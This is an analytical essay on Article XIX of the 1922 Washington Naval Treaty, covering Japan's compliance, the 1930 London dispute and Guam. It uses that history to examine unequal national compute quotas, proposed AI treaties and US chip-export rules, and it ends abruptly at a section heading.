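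Even if both men had agreed on one in ten, an average would hide the most important feature of the bargain. Congress was most likely to pay for a base on Guam when relations with Japan were bad, which was also when the base would have mattered most to both countries. The United States therefore gave up little in the calm of 1922 but could lose a great deal in a crisis. The critics were thinking of that crisis, while Hughes was thinking of the likely years. For Japan, the promise worked like insurance, which can be worth having even if it is never needed.

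Giving up an unused right is worth much less to the other side if the giver can take it back quickly. The right to fortify Pacific bases was slow to take back, because a dockyard takes years to build and a government had to give two years' notice before leaving the treaty. Even in 1939, after the treaty had expired, Time's *Windy Guam* reported three days of angry debate in the House over spending $5 million on Guam.

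The clause was weaker against substitutes for fixed bases. Article XIX did not stop the United States from building floating docks, and each one would have made its promise about Guam slightly less valuable to Japan.

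## Was the clause kept, and why did it stop satisfying Japan?

The three powers seem to have kept Article XIX until it lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan wanted the freeze on bases throughout, and still hoped to renew it that year. But its navy would no longer accept the 60 per cent ratio, and the treaty gave Japan no way to leave the ratio without also losing the freeze.

### Did Japan stop building?

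Japan began complying with the clause seventeen months before the treaty took effect. On 2 March 1922, less than a month after the signing, its consul-general in Sydney published an official cablegram, which the Christchurch newspaper Press printed as *Pacific Fortifications* (1922). According to the cablegram, Japan was stopping its fortification of the Bonin Islands and Oshima at once, but would maintain its existing forts and naval bases at Formosa and the Pescadores, which the treaty allowed.

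The cablegram also helps explain the January quarrel over the Bonins. Japan had been building there, so its government was protecting that construction as well as a claim about which islands belonged to Japan proper.

The treaty had no inspectors, so other governments could not easily confirm that work had stopped. This mattered less for dockyards than for guns, because a yard that can repair battleships is hard to hide from passing ships. A few extra guns on a hillside would have been much easier to hide, but they would not have changed the course of a war.

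### The mandated islands

Article XIX did not list the islands that caused the most suspicion. Japan governed the Marshalls, the Carolines and all the Marianas except Guam under a League of Nations mandate. *Tactical Planning for the Marshalls*, a history of the American invasion of 1944, quotes the mandate's ban on "the establishment of fortifications or military and naval bases". A base there would have broken Japan's promise to the League without violating Article XIX, but it would still have worried the US Navy, whose planned route to Japan ran through these islands.

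The ban was vague. King, in *The Islands of the Japanese Mandate in 1937*, a paper about Amelia Earhart's disappearance, points out that the mandate did not define a fortification or a base. Japan was developing the islands quickly, and by the late 1920s it had dredged harbours at Saipan and Palau for its growing fishing and cargo fleets. Warships could also use the deeper harbours. The Japanese military had been surveying the islands since 1921 to prepare to occupy them quickly if war came, but surveys and plans did not break the ban.

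Japan made the suspicion worse by keeping foreigners out. In 1922 it agreed to let American commercial ships into the islands' waters, but its rules for visiting ports were so complicated that they effectively excluded foreign shipping. King thinks the rules were probably meant to protect a trading monopoly. The rules also left American naval intelligence with very little information. It sent agents posing as traders and scientists during the 1920s, but one of the best, the naturalist Hans Hornbostel, could report only that unusually large amounts of oil and petrol seemed to be coming ashore at Saipan.

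The League's Mandates Commission had no more success. It repeatedly asked Japan what it was building. According to *Mandated Islands*, a press cable of January 1936, Japan answered only in general terms that the work was limited to harbour improvements. The same month, The Spectator's *Japan's Island Wall* described a chain of Japanese islands running from the Kuriles to the equator and asked whether the southern half was fortified.

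Most historians now think Japan had not fortified its mandated islands by 1937. King, who relies heavily on Mark Peattie's research, finds no evidence that Japan had broken the mandate's terms by then. In Peattie's view, a pilot flying over the Marianas or the Carolines that year would have seen facilities like those Pan American Airways had on Guam. Over the Marshalls, the pilot might have seen warships, which no agreement barred, but no improvements even for commercial aircraft.

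The strongest evidence against Japan is Aslito airfield on Saipan, which it began in 1934, while both the mandate and the naval treaty were in force. The archaeologist D. Colt Denfeld found that building plans for such facilities showed mostly bombproof structures, including some for purely military work such as assembling torpedoes. If the plans for Aslito were military from the start, Japan broke its promise to the League at least two years before the naval treaty ended. Peattie's work somewhat supports this suspicion, as he found that between 1934 and 1937 the navy steadily took over decisions about where and how to build.

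Most of the heavy construction came later. Spennemann's *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia* dates the start of construction at Wotje, which became the main seaplane base in the Marshalls, to late 1939. Article XIX had lapsed nearly three years earlier, though Japan had acquired the islands on condition that they stay unfortified.

Japan therefore probably kept its promise about the mandated islands for more than a decade, but it got almost no credit. Because Japan was so secretive, foreign governments could not tell a civilian harbour from a disguised naval base, and many assumed that it was building bases.

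### Why the ratio was harder to live with

The freeze was easy to keep because it only required governments not to add fortifications on some islands. It saved money, and Japanese officers liked that it made operations harder for the American fleet. The ratio was much harder on them. Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes how the naval cuts ended officers' careers as well as scrapping ships. The 1922 entering class at Japan's Naval Academy was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Three of the young officers involved in the plot that killed Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932 came from the classes these cuts hit hardest.

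Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922 and remained navy minister for nearly a year. He wanted to allow civilians to serve as navy minister and to put the Naval General Staff, which planned operations, firmly under the minister's control. Kato Kanji, his opponent at Washington, had become vice-chief of that staff in May and strongly opposed the changes.

The staff agreed on a new Imperial National Defence Policy with the army before consulting Kato Tomosaburo, who was seriously ill and felt he had to consent. The policy, which the government adopted in February 1923, named the United States as the main enemy of both services and predicted that American economic ambitions in China would "sooner or later" lead to a clash. Asada finds this ironic because the treaty had just made it impractical for either navy to attack across the Pacific.

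Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, the month the treaty took effect. The American admiral William Pratt, who had worked for naval limitation, wrote to a Japanese friend that while Kato was in charge, Pratt had thought the two countries could settle any misunderstanding. Kato had persuaded his government that American bases mattered more than a few extra battleships, but he had overruled his officers without convincing them. None of his successors as navy minister had the authority to keep overruling them.

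The navy tried to make up for its smaller fleet by training harder. Kato Kanji took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926 and ordered relentless night exercises. On a moonless night in August 1927, a double collision between four of his warships caused 120 casualties. He told his commanders to devote themselves even more to such drills, which he said had taken all the navy's energies since it accepted the 10:10:6 ratio.

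Officers could easily blame the ratio for nights like that. The benefit of the freeze was harder to notice, because it was a dockyard that the Americans had not built. But Japanese officers did see Admiral Coontz's cruise to Australia and New Zealand in 1925. Kato Kanji and his subordinates regarded it as a full rehearsal for an attack across the Pacific, and it suggested that the American fleet could travel a long way without new bases.

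### A payment for battleships only

Supporters of the treaty still held important posts in the navy. In September 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo concluded that the treaty was "on the whole advantageous" to Japan because it restrained two much richer rivals. But it said Japan had accepted 60 per cent in capital ships only in return for the freeze, and had never abandoned its general claim to 70. The committee considered 70 per cent in cruisers, destroyers and submarines "absolutely necessary".

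This was a reasonable reading of the 1922 bargain. When the United States later proposed extending the 60 per cent ratio to these other types, it asked Japan for a further concession without offering another freeze.

The Americans first tried at a conference in Geneva in 1927. The Japanese delegates were willing to accept 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, which with equality in submarines would have given Japan 68.7 per cent overall. Osumi Mineo, the vice-minister of the navy and an ally of Kato Kanji, told them to withdraw the offer. The conference then broke down because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers, so Japan did not have to decide whether to walk out over the difference between 68.7 and 70 per cent.

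### London, 1930

The decision came at the London Naval Conference of 1930. Japan's navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage overall, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers (those with eight-inch guns), and 78,000 tons of submarines. The table shows what Japan got.

| Type | United States, tons | Japan, tons | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
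| Destroyers | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan's total was 1,290 tons short of 70 per cent of the American total, less than the weight of one large destroyer. Japan was 17,600 tons short in heavy cruisers, or nearly two ships, but the United States promised not to complete three of its own before the treaty expired in 1936. Until then Japan would have about 72 per cent of the American heavy cruiser tonnage.

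The Naval General Staff, which Kato Kanji now headed, cared more about the tonnage of individual ship types than the total. It planned to use submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Equality with the United States in submarines therefore did little to satisfy the staff, because Japan's submarines were meant to attack battleships and the terms allowed 25,300 fewer tons of submarines than Japan wanted. Kato Kanji compared the terms to a pie crust without any filling.

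Even officers who supported naval limitation resented the American position. British codebreakers deciphered many of the Japanese messages, two of which appear in Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*. In one, sent by the navy ministry in Tokyo on 8 February, Rear-Admiral Hori Teikichi, a well-known advocate of limitation, complained that ignoring Japan's demands "must be considered an insult". Commenting on the messages in the same work, the historian Peter Mauch suggests that moderates like Hori needed American and British concessions to overcome the officers who insisted on 70 per cent.

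They did get concessions. The delegates wrote to Tokyo on 14 March that the Americans had "practically recognised" an overall ratio of 70 per cent, and warned that Japan would suffer if its attitude wrecked the conference. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi had told the navy that his decision would stand even if it cost him his office or his life. He agreed with the delegates and accepted the terms on 1 April.

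Japan arguably did better on ships in 1930 than in 1921, yet the revolt was much worse, partly because nobody had Kato Tomosaburo's control over the navy. The navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, was a delegate in London, where he signed a telegram asking the government to accept the compromise and then sent another withdrawing his support. Admiral Togo, who had approved 60 per cent in 1921, now said he would rather walk out than yield at all. The freeze was also eight years old by then, so Hamaguchi could not present it as something he had won.

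The dispute soon became a fight over whether the government could overrule the Naval General Staff on the size of the fleet. In July the emperor's Supreme Military Council formally advised against continuing the London treaty after 1936. In November a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who later died of his wounds.

### The demand for equality

Hamaguchi had won the vote on the London treaty, but his opponents took control of the navy. Osumi became navy minister in 1933 and forced out several senior officers who had supported limitation, including Hori. The navy also raised its demand from 70 per cent to equality with the United States and Britain.

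Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, which therefore expired two years later. In 1936 it also withdrew from a new naval conference in London. The decision to end the treaty was probably less a part of a single plan than it appears in *War Comes*, a US Marine Corps history that presents the notice as a step in the aggression that led to Japan's attack on China in 1937. The officers who wanted to leave the treaty had been saying so since 1922, long before Japan's government agreed.

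Status was a large part of their complaint. In February 1930 Kato Kanji wrote to a colleague in London that the real issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". The demand for equality fits this explanation well, because by the navy's old rule a fleet with 70 per cent of America's strength was enough to defend Japan.

Equality was also an unrealistic aim for Japan, a poorer country, because without a treaty the United States could build far more ships. The moderates understood this. Mauch quotes Admiral Suzuki Kantaro as saying that "only the mediocre could clamour for 70 percent or nothing".

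### How technology weakened the freeze

Japanese planners also had military reasons to think that 70 per cent was no longer enough. In a study of late 1929, the Naval General Staff argued that the new 10,000-ton cruisers had the range to link American outposts from the Philippines and Guam to Hawaii, Samoa and the Aleutians. It concluded that the Pacific had been "seemingly reduced to an American lake" and that Japan was losing the protection of distance.

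The freeze on bases had been valuable because of that distance, so if the study was right, Japan's compensation was shrinking. The staff had a reason to exaggerate, since it was arguing for more Japanese cruisers. But the problem was real, and the Washington treaty had contributed to it by limiting the size of cruisers but not their number.

Aircraft also threatened the freeze, because Article XIX did not mention them and seaplanes could manage without most of the works it banned. According to *Japanese Sea Plane Operations in the Marshall Islands* (Spennemann, 1998), a temporary seaplane base needed only a calm lagoon and a tender, a ship that supplied and serviced the planes. The crews could sleep in tents on the beach. In March 1942, two Japanese flying boats refuelled from submarines at a reef north-west of Hawaii and bombed Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is.

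This kind of operation could help both sides, and Japan had hundreds of suitable islands. It also became practical too late to explain why Japan left the treaty. Japan's navy received its first reliable long-range flying boat in 1936, more than a year after Japan had given notice. The American plan for a mobile base with floating docks could have weakened the freeze earlier, but the US Navy had not built the large docks the plan needed.

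Japan wanted to keep the freeze, which is the best evidence that it still had value. New technology probably made some officers less satisfied with 60 or 70 per cent, but the Japanese government still cared about American bases at Guam and in the Philippines.

### China

The navy's complaints were also tied to disagreement over China. Kato Kanji told Hamaguchi in 1930 that the United States wanted to dominate China, and that only Japan's armament and America's inability to attack across the Pacific were preventing it from doing so. By that reasoning, accepting a smaller fleet meant giving the United States more control over Japan's policy in Asia.

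The moderates also linked the navy to Japan's policy in China. Nomura's committee called the navy a "silent power" that could deter the United States from obstructing Japan there. But in 1928 the committee thought that relations with the United States had greatly improved and that the Americans were becoming more sympathetic to Japan's policy in China. If so, Japan could pursue its interests there without a larger navy.

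That became much harder to believe after September 1931, when Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The United States opposed the conquest, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League. Friendly relations with Washington had been one of Kato Tomosaburo's main reasons for accepting 60 per cent. Once Japan put its position in China ahead of those relations, its leaders had much less reason to overrule the navy.

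Resentment of an inferior rank was strong in the navy from the beginning, before the trouble in Manchuria and long-range flying boats. It did not become national policy while governments still valued American goodwill and could find admirals to support them. This order of events suggests that Japan's aims in China and the purge of those admirals probably did more to end the bargain than any loss in the value of the freeze.

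Japan's aims in China gave it a reason to keep the freeze on fortifications, because an American base at Guam would have made a war over China more dangerous for Japan. Those aims also gave it a reason to want more ships, but the treaty did not allow Japan to have both the freeze and a larger fleet.

### The British proposal of 1936

A few months before the treaty expired, Britain proposed renewing Article XIX as a separate agreement. American diplomats and officers met to discuss the proposal and decided against it. Pell's memorandum records their reasons.

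Norman Davis, who led the meeting, did not understand what Britain wanted. Early in 1936 the British diplomat Robert Craigie had told him that renewing the clause would help the British government resist pressure to fortify Hong Kong, a step that might provoke Japan into fortifying Formosa. Now Britain wanted to amend the clause so that it could modernize its existing fortifications and strengthen Hong Kong. Davis also feared that talks would lead to a non-aggression pact that constrained Britain and the United States while leaving Japan free to deal with the Soviet Union.

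Nobody at the meeting argued for building bases in the Philippines. Admiral William Standley, the navy's representative, said that the United States had failed to fortify the islands in 38 years and that it was absurd to talk of starting now. General Stanley Embick called the islands indefensible and described the fortress of Corregidor as merely "a place where the flag might be kept flying".

So the Americans refused to give up a right they did not expect to use, as Hughes had hesitated to do in 1921. Their main reason was that the freeze had been part of a larger exchange. Mr Dooman, the diplomat who had searched the 1921 minutes, argued that the freeze was an American concession and should not become an independent agreement unless the other parties offered something in return. Davis said that in 1922 the United States had given up its superior position in the Pacific for a pledge of political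 stability, and had received extreme instability instead.

This was a sensible way to bargain, because if Japan could leave the ratio and keep the freeze, it would have the compensation without accepting a smaller fleet, and other governments would have less reason to keep their side of such agreements. Dooman also expected the United States to face a totally new situation in the region in about ten years, and he did not want to limit its choices before then. Congress had already arranged for the Philippines to become independent in 1946.

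The meeting barely considered that letting Article XIX expire would also free Japan to build on Formosa, the Bonins and the Kuriles. Japan was more likely than the United States to use this freedom. Davis recognised that Japan might take the refusal as a sign of hostility, but he and the others agreed that renewing one part of the settlement made no sense just after Japan had rejected the rest.

### Guam without the treaty

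From 1 January 1937 the United States could build whatever it wanted on Guam. Nearly two years later, in December 1938, a navy board under Rear Admiral Arthur Hepburn reported on the country's need for new bases and recommended developing the island. The board proposed facilities for aircraft and submarines, and treated a full fleet base as a separate question. Hepburn argued that even the smaller project would help protect the Philippines and make it harder for an enemy to attack Hawaii from the west.

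The navy asked Congress for an initial $5 million, although Admiral William Leahy, the chief of naval operations, said that adequate air and submarine facilities would cost about $80 million. President Franklin Roosevelt gave the project little help, and in January 1939 he told reporters that he did not intend to support the navy's proposal, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Far East* (1939). A bill that included Guam reached Congress the next day, and *Guam Island*, another press cable, reported that its sponsors claimed to have "the Administration's approval".

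In February the House Naval Affairs Committee backed the bill, which covered Guam and ten other sites. *Defence At Guam* put the total cost at $52 million. The full House removed Guam from the bill by 205 votes to 168, then approved the remaining bases by 368 to 4. Opponents thought the work on Guam would waste money and probably provoke Japan.

The vote was closer than the result suggests, so it supports Hughes's view that Congress would not pay for such a base less strongly than it appears to. Time's *Windy Guam* reported that about 20 members changed sides after a supporter of the project, Mr May, asked whether they were "Americans or Japanese". A switch of 19 votes would have reversed the result. Hughes was right about what Congress was likely to do, but with a margin that small, it was reasonable for Japan to want a promise.

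Congress became more willing as the danger grew. The Reading Eagle's *Island bases get approval* (1941) reports that in February 1941, after secret testimony from the navy's commanders, the same committee unanimously recommended developing Guam and Samoa as "lookout stations" for naval aircraft. This was still far less than the main fleet base the Joint Board had recommended in 1920, and very little time was left to build anything.

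Japanese troops landed on Guam on 10 December 1941, local time, two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the American governor surrendered about six hours later. The clause may have contributed to the island's weakness, since it stopped any construction there for almost fifteen years. In January 1940 the U.S. Naval Institute's *Guam Our Western Outpost* called the clause a further blow to a station that the navy was already neglecting because it had better harbours elsewhere and its ships burned oil.

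The clause had expired five years before Guam fell, and Congress had rejected even a modest project there in the meantime. The island's fall does not show that the freeze caused the war, which grew out of Japan's expansion in Asia and American opposition to it. A base on Guam might have made Japan more cautious, or might have given it a reason to attack sooner. American planners had expected to lose the island early in a war with Japan before anyone proposed the treaty.

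## What would a state lose under a smaller compute quota, and what has been offered in return?

A state that accepted a smaller compute quota than its rivals would train AI models more slowly and have less capacity to run them. It might also fall behind in AI research, become militarily weaker and lose standing among the major powers. Nobody can measure these losses from experience, because by early December 2026 no state had agreed to such a quota. Most published plans for limiting AI set the same limit for every country, so they offer nothing specifically for accepting a smaller quota.

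### A 5:5:3 ratio in chips

Suppose three states cap their combined compute at 100 units and divide it 5:5:3. The two larger states get about 38.5 units each and the smaller state gets about 23.1. If a training run, the long calculation that produces a model, takes 90 days on a larger state's whole quota, the same run takes 150 days on the smaller state's, provided both use their chips equally well.

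A two-month delay grows if the states train one model after another. The larger holder finishes its second model on day 180 and its third on day 270, while the smaller holder finishes them on days 300 and 450. By the third model, the smaller holder is six months behind.

The smaller holder could stop the gap from growing by also training for 90 days each time and accepting a model trained with 60 per cent as much computation. Its delay would then depend on how fast training methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the smaller holder would reach each level about five and a half months after the larger one. Scher and colleagues also thought the nearest Chinese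 company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. By these rough figures, a 5:3 ratio would have kept China about as far behind as it already was in 2025.

So far, every chip in the example has been used for training, but states also need chips to run finished models. Suppose a larger holder uses half its quota, 19.2 units, to run models for its businesses and public services, and the smaller holder wants to provide the same amount for its own.

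| | Larger holder | Smaller holder | Smaller as a share of larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 38.5 | 23.1 | 60% |
| Running models for the economy | 19.2 | 19.2 | 100% |
| Left for training, research and military use | 19.2 | 3.8 | 20% |

A state with a smaller quota can match its rival's use of compute in the economy only by falling much further behind in every other use. Japan did not face this choice over battleships, because they had no civilian use. A large population makes the problem worse. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so with 60 per cent of the American quota it would have about 15 per cent as much compute per person.

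### Research, war and rank

Researchers use compute to test new methods, so a smaller quota means fewer experiments. This may become the most serious loss. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do AI research, they could produce much more capable systems within months or a couple of years. The state with the larger quota could then run more AI systems for research, and its lead might widen instead of staying at five or six months.

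The military loss is harder to estimate, though governments clearly expect one. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on chip exports, lists weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyber operations among the dangers of AI in the wrong hands. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A state with a smaller quota would have the same worry about a state with a larger one, and would have less compute to defend itself.

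Japan's naval officers could calculate the share they needed from their rule about the margin an attacker required. Compute has no such accepted rule, and a cyberattack does not weaken with distance as a fleet does. A defender that can repair its own software first might manage with fewer chips than an attacker. But Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack critical networks before other AI systems have finished securing them, and during that period a state with little compute to spare would be more exposed.

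Loss of rank may be the hardest to compensate. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Bessent thinks China's effort to build its own AI chips is probably many years behind. If he is right, 60 per cent of the American total could be more compute than China would soon have without an agreement, and the United States, rather than China, might object to the ratio. But China would still give up the chance to catch up later, as Japan did when Hughes made the relative sizes of the 1921 fleets a lasting ratio.

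How large a state's loss seems depends on whether it compares its quota with its rival's or with what it would have if the talks failed. Kato Tomosaburo considered what Japan would have without an agreement and accepted 60 per cent, while Kato Kanji compared Japan's share with its rival's and called it an unequal treaty.

### What the United States and China have agreed

A quota agreement would have to include the United States and China, whose leaders have so far agreed only on smaller matters. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely that month, but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks.

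Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. His account mentions no limit on how much compute either country may hold. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the meeting left open. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

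Hughes opened the 1921 conference with a list of ships, but the details of a compute quota are likely to remain vague without government interest. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that important groups might not engage with proposals to pace AI development until one or both governments treated the idea as at least possible.

### One limit for every country

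Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. In November 2025 they proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

The plan would limit training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that they use. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The plan would also restrict research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more computation.

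*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same main limit and a lower one of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. It would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft rates the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them at full speed would take about two years to reach the main limit, so a small undeclared cluster would not be much use for cheating.

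Applying the same limit on training runs to every country takes away much of the training advantage of a country with more chips. A country with 1,000 H100s working at half their rated speed could train the largest permitted model in a little over three weeks. A country with 600 would need less than six weeks, and neither could legally train anything bigger.

But both drafts limit the size of a training run without setting how many chips each country may own, so they don't address unequal shares. A country that starts with ten times as many chips as its neighbour can still run ten times as many copies of a model. The Washington treaty similarly limited the size of each cruiser but not how many each country could build.

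An equal limit also preserves any lead a country already has in trained models. The strongest existing models took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current AI technology, so a country whose companies own such models would keep them, but other countries could not legally train their own.

The drafts do offer states incentives to join. Scher and colleagues suggest "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and sanctions or visa bans where stronger incentives are needed. Under the annotated treaty, only members could own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members could also contribute voluntarily to one another's safety research and beneficial uses of AI.

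These terms reward a state for joining, whatever share of the world's compute it holds, whereas Article XIX was a response to Japan's smaller fleet. If states negotiated unequal quotas, the benefits in the drafts would probably not be enough by themselves to compensate states with smaller quotas, because states with larger quotas would receive them too.

The drafts differ more in the rank they give states. The plan by Scher and colleagues would put an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and others could be added later. The annotated treaty would have a council of 15, with one vote each for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A middle-sized country might find the same training limit easier to accept if it had some say in changing it. The annotated treaty also cites the Washington treaty as a precedent,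 but for its table of ships to scrap, not for its ratios.

Salib and Goldstein address China's likely refusal to remain second. They think the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Unlike a side-payment, such a threat makes refusal worse without making the deal more attractive. Fear of a naval race helped secure Japan's consent but did not reconcile its navy to the ratio, and China might likewise remain dissatisfied with a quota it accepted under pressure.

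### The AI Diffusion rule

The closest approach to national compute quotas was the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued unilaterally on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The figures below come from the White House fact sheet and are in "advanced GPUs", the type of chip that developers use for most AI work.

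| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Other countries outside the "countries of concern" | About 50,000 GPUs per country |
| The same countries, if their governments signed an arrangement with the United States | Up to 100,000 |
| A company from one of these countries that met American security standards | Up to 320,000 over two years |
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 each, not counted against a country's limit |

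China and the other countries of concern had no such allowance, and the rule tightened existing controls on them.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the ordinary limit for 2025 to 2027 as 790 million in "total processing performance" (TPP), the unit the rule uses. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,840. The same limit applied to countries as different as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia.

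The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that wrote the rule, did not count approved companies' purchases toward their countries' limits, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. One approved company could therefore buy more than six times as many chips as the ordinary limit for its whole country. The caps thus served more to persuade governments and companies to accept American conditions than to impose a fixed ration. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes conditions on where buyers could install the chips and how they had to secure them.

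A government could double its chip limit by bringing its export controls, clean energy and technology security into line with American policy. This was a real exchange, but unlike the one in 1922 it did not restrain the larger holder, since the United States accepted no limit on its own compute.

Even with a doubled limit, a country still ranked below the 18 countries that had no limit. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the rule as implying a "two-tiered world order" in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest. A larger allowance could ease a chip shortage without removing that complaint about unequal status.

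American supporters of limits said openly that they wanted the United States to stay ahead. In April 2025, as the new administration considered the rule's future, the think tank CNAS (2025) called compute "America's most defensible advantage". It recommended keeping caps of some kind on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which it thought could overtake the United States.

No one learned whether an extra 50,000 GPUs would satisfy anyone. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month BIS told its enforcement officers to ignore it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal repeal of most of the rule to 19 November 2026 and describes protests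 from industry and from American partners and allies.

### Licences and deals instead of caps

The Trump administration replaced the country limits with export promotion, individual deals and licences. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to sell allies and partners complete packages of American chips, models and applications (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, 2025).

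He also decided to allow sales of some advanced chips to China and other countries if the US government received 25 per cent of the profit, MeriTalk reported. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* criticises the administration for "auctioning access to the highest bidder". These deals were the reverse of a side-payment, because the country with less compute had to pay the one with more. According to Bessent, China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, while it tries to develop its own.

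The November 2026 rule tightened the licensing. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop buyers from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

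Brazil is no longer capped at 50,000 GPUs, but it has no guaranteed allowance either. A government planning data centres may prefer a modest number of GPUs it can rely on over a larger number that depends on future licences. The Diffusion rule offered only part of that certainty, since BIS had not set country limits for later years.

### Is there a ton of compute?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, doubts that a treaty could measure AI at all. Its *AI Dialogue with China* advised the United States to talk to China but sign nothing, and argued that there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". Counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, gives little idea of its ability. A research programme that obeys a treaty may also look the same as one that breaks it.

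R Street also cites the Washington treaty to warn that the side willing to leave an agreement gains an advantage. It dates Japan's withdrawal and unrestricted naval building to 1934, but Japan only gave notice that year, which left the other powers two years to prepare.

The objection to counting parameters is sound, but a compute quota would count chips. The US government already sets export limits in terms of total processing performance (TPP), and the annotated treaty defines an H100-equivalent. Chips are easier to count than research projects because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, though checking what people do with them is a separate and harder problem.

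Tonnage was a crude measure too. The experts of 1921 could not agree on which ships to count, and a ton of an old battleship counted the same as a ton of the new *Mutsu*. TPP also leaves out important differences, such as a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which affect how well the chip runs large models. Governments could still use TPP if they found its errors acceptably small.

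R Street makes a stronger argument about the link between what a treaty can count and what a country can do. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, after five years a fixed quota would be able to do what once took 243 times as much computation. Battleships improved far more slowly between 1922 and 1936.

The improvement might also reach some states before others. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If the smaller holder in a 5:5:3 agreement found something as good and kept it secret, its three units would do the work of more than 21, against five for each of its rivals. A confident state might accept a smaller quota in the hope of such a discovery. The larger holders would then have a strong reason to demand limits on research too,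 which both drafts include, and those limits would remove the smaller state's best chance of catching up.

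## Could limits on the larger holders do what Article XIX did?

Limits on how the larger holders use their compute could reassure a state with a smaller quota, but probably less reliably than Article XIX reassured Japan. The most promising limits change the wiring of data centres, because inspectors can see the wiring and an operator needs time to undo the change, whereas a promise about software is much easier to reverse.

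Article XIX was a restraint, meaning a limit on what the larger holder may build or do. A security guarantee would instead have promised to defend Japan, or not to attack or coerce it. An access right would have entitled Japan to use something American, such as a dockyard or an oil supply. The Four-Power Treaty came closer to a guarantee, though it promised only respect and consultation.

The difference matters most in a crisis. A state that relies on a guarantee needs another government to keep its word when that is hardest, and the owner of a resource can cut off access to it. A restraint takes effect before the crisis. If Guam had no dockyard when a war began, the American fleet would have to do without one for a long time, whatever Washington then thought of the treaty.

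The freeze on bases made the American fleet harder to use near Japan without shrinking it. An equivalent for compute would let the larger holder keep its full quota but stop it from using the extra chips in the way the smaller holder fears most.

### Five tests from 1922

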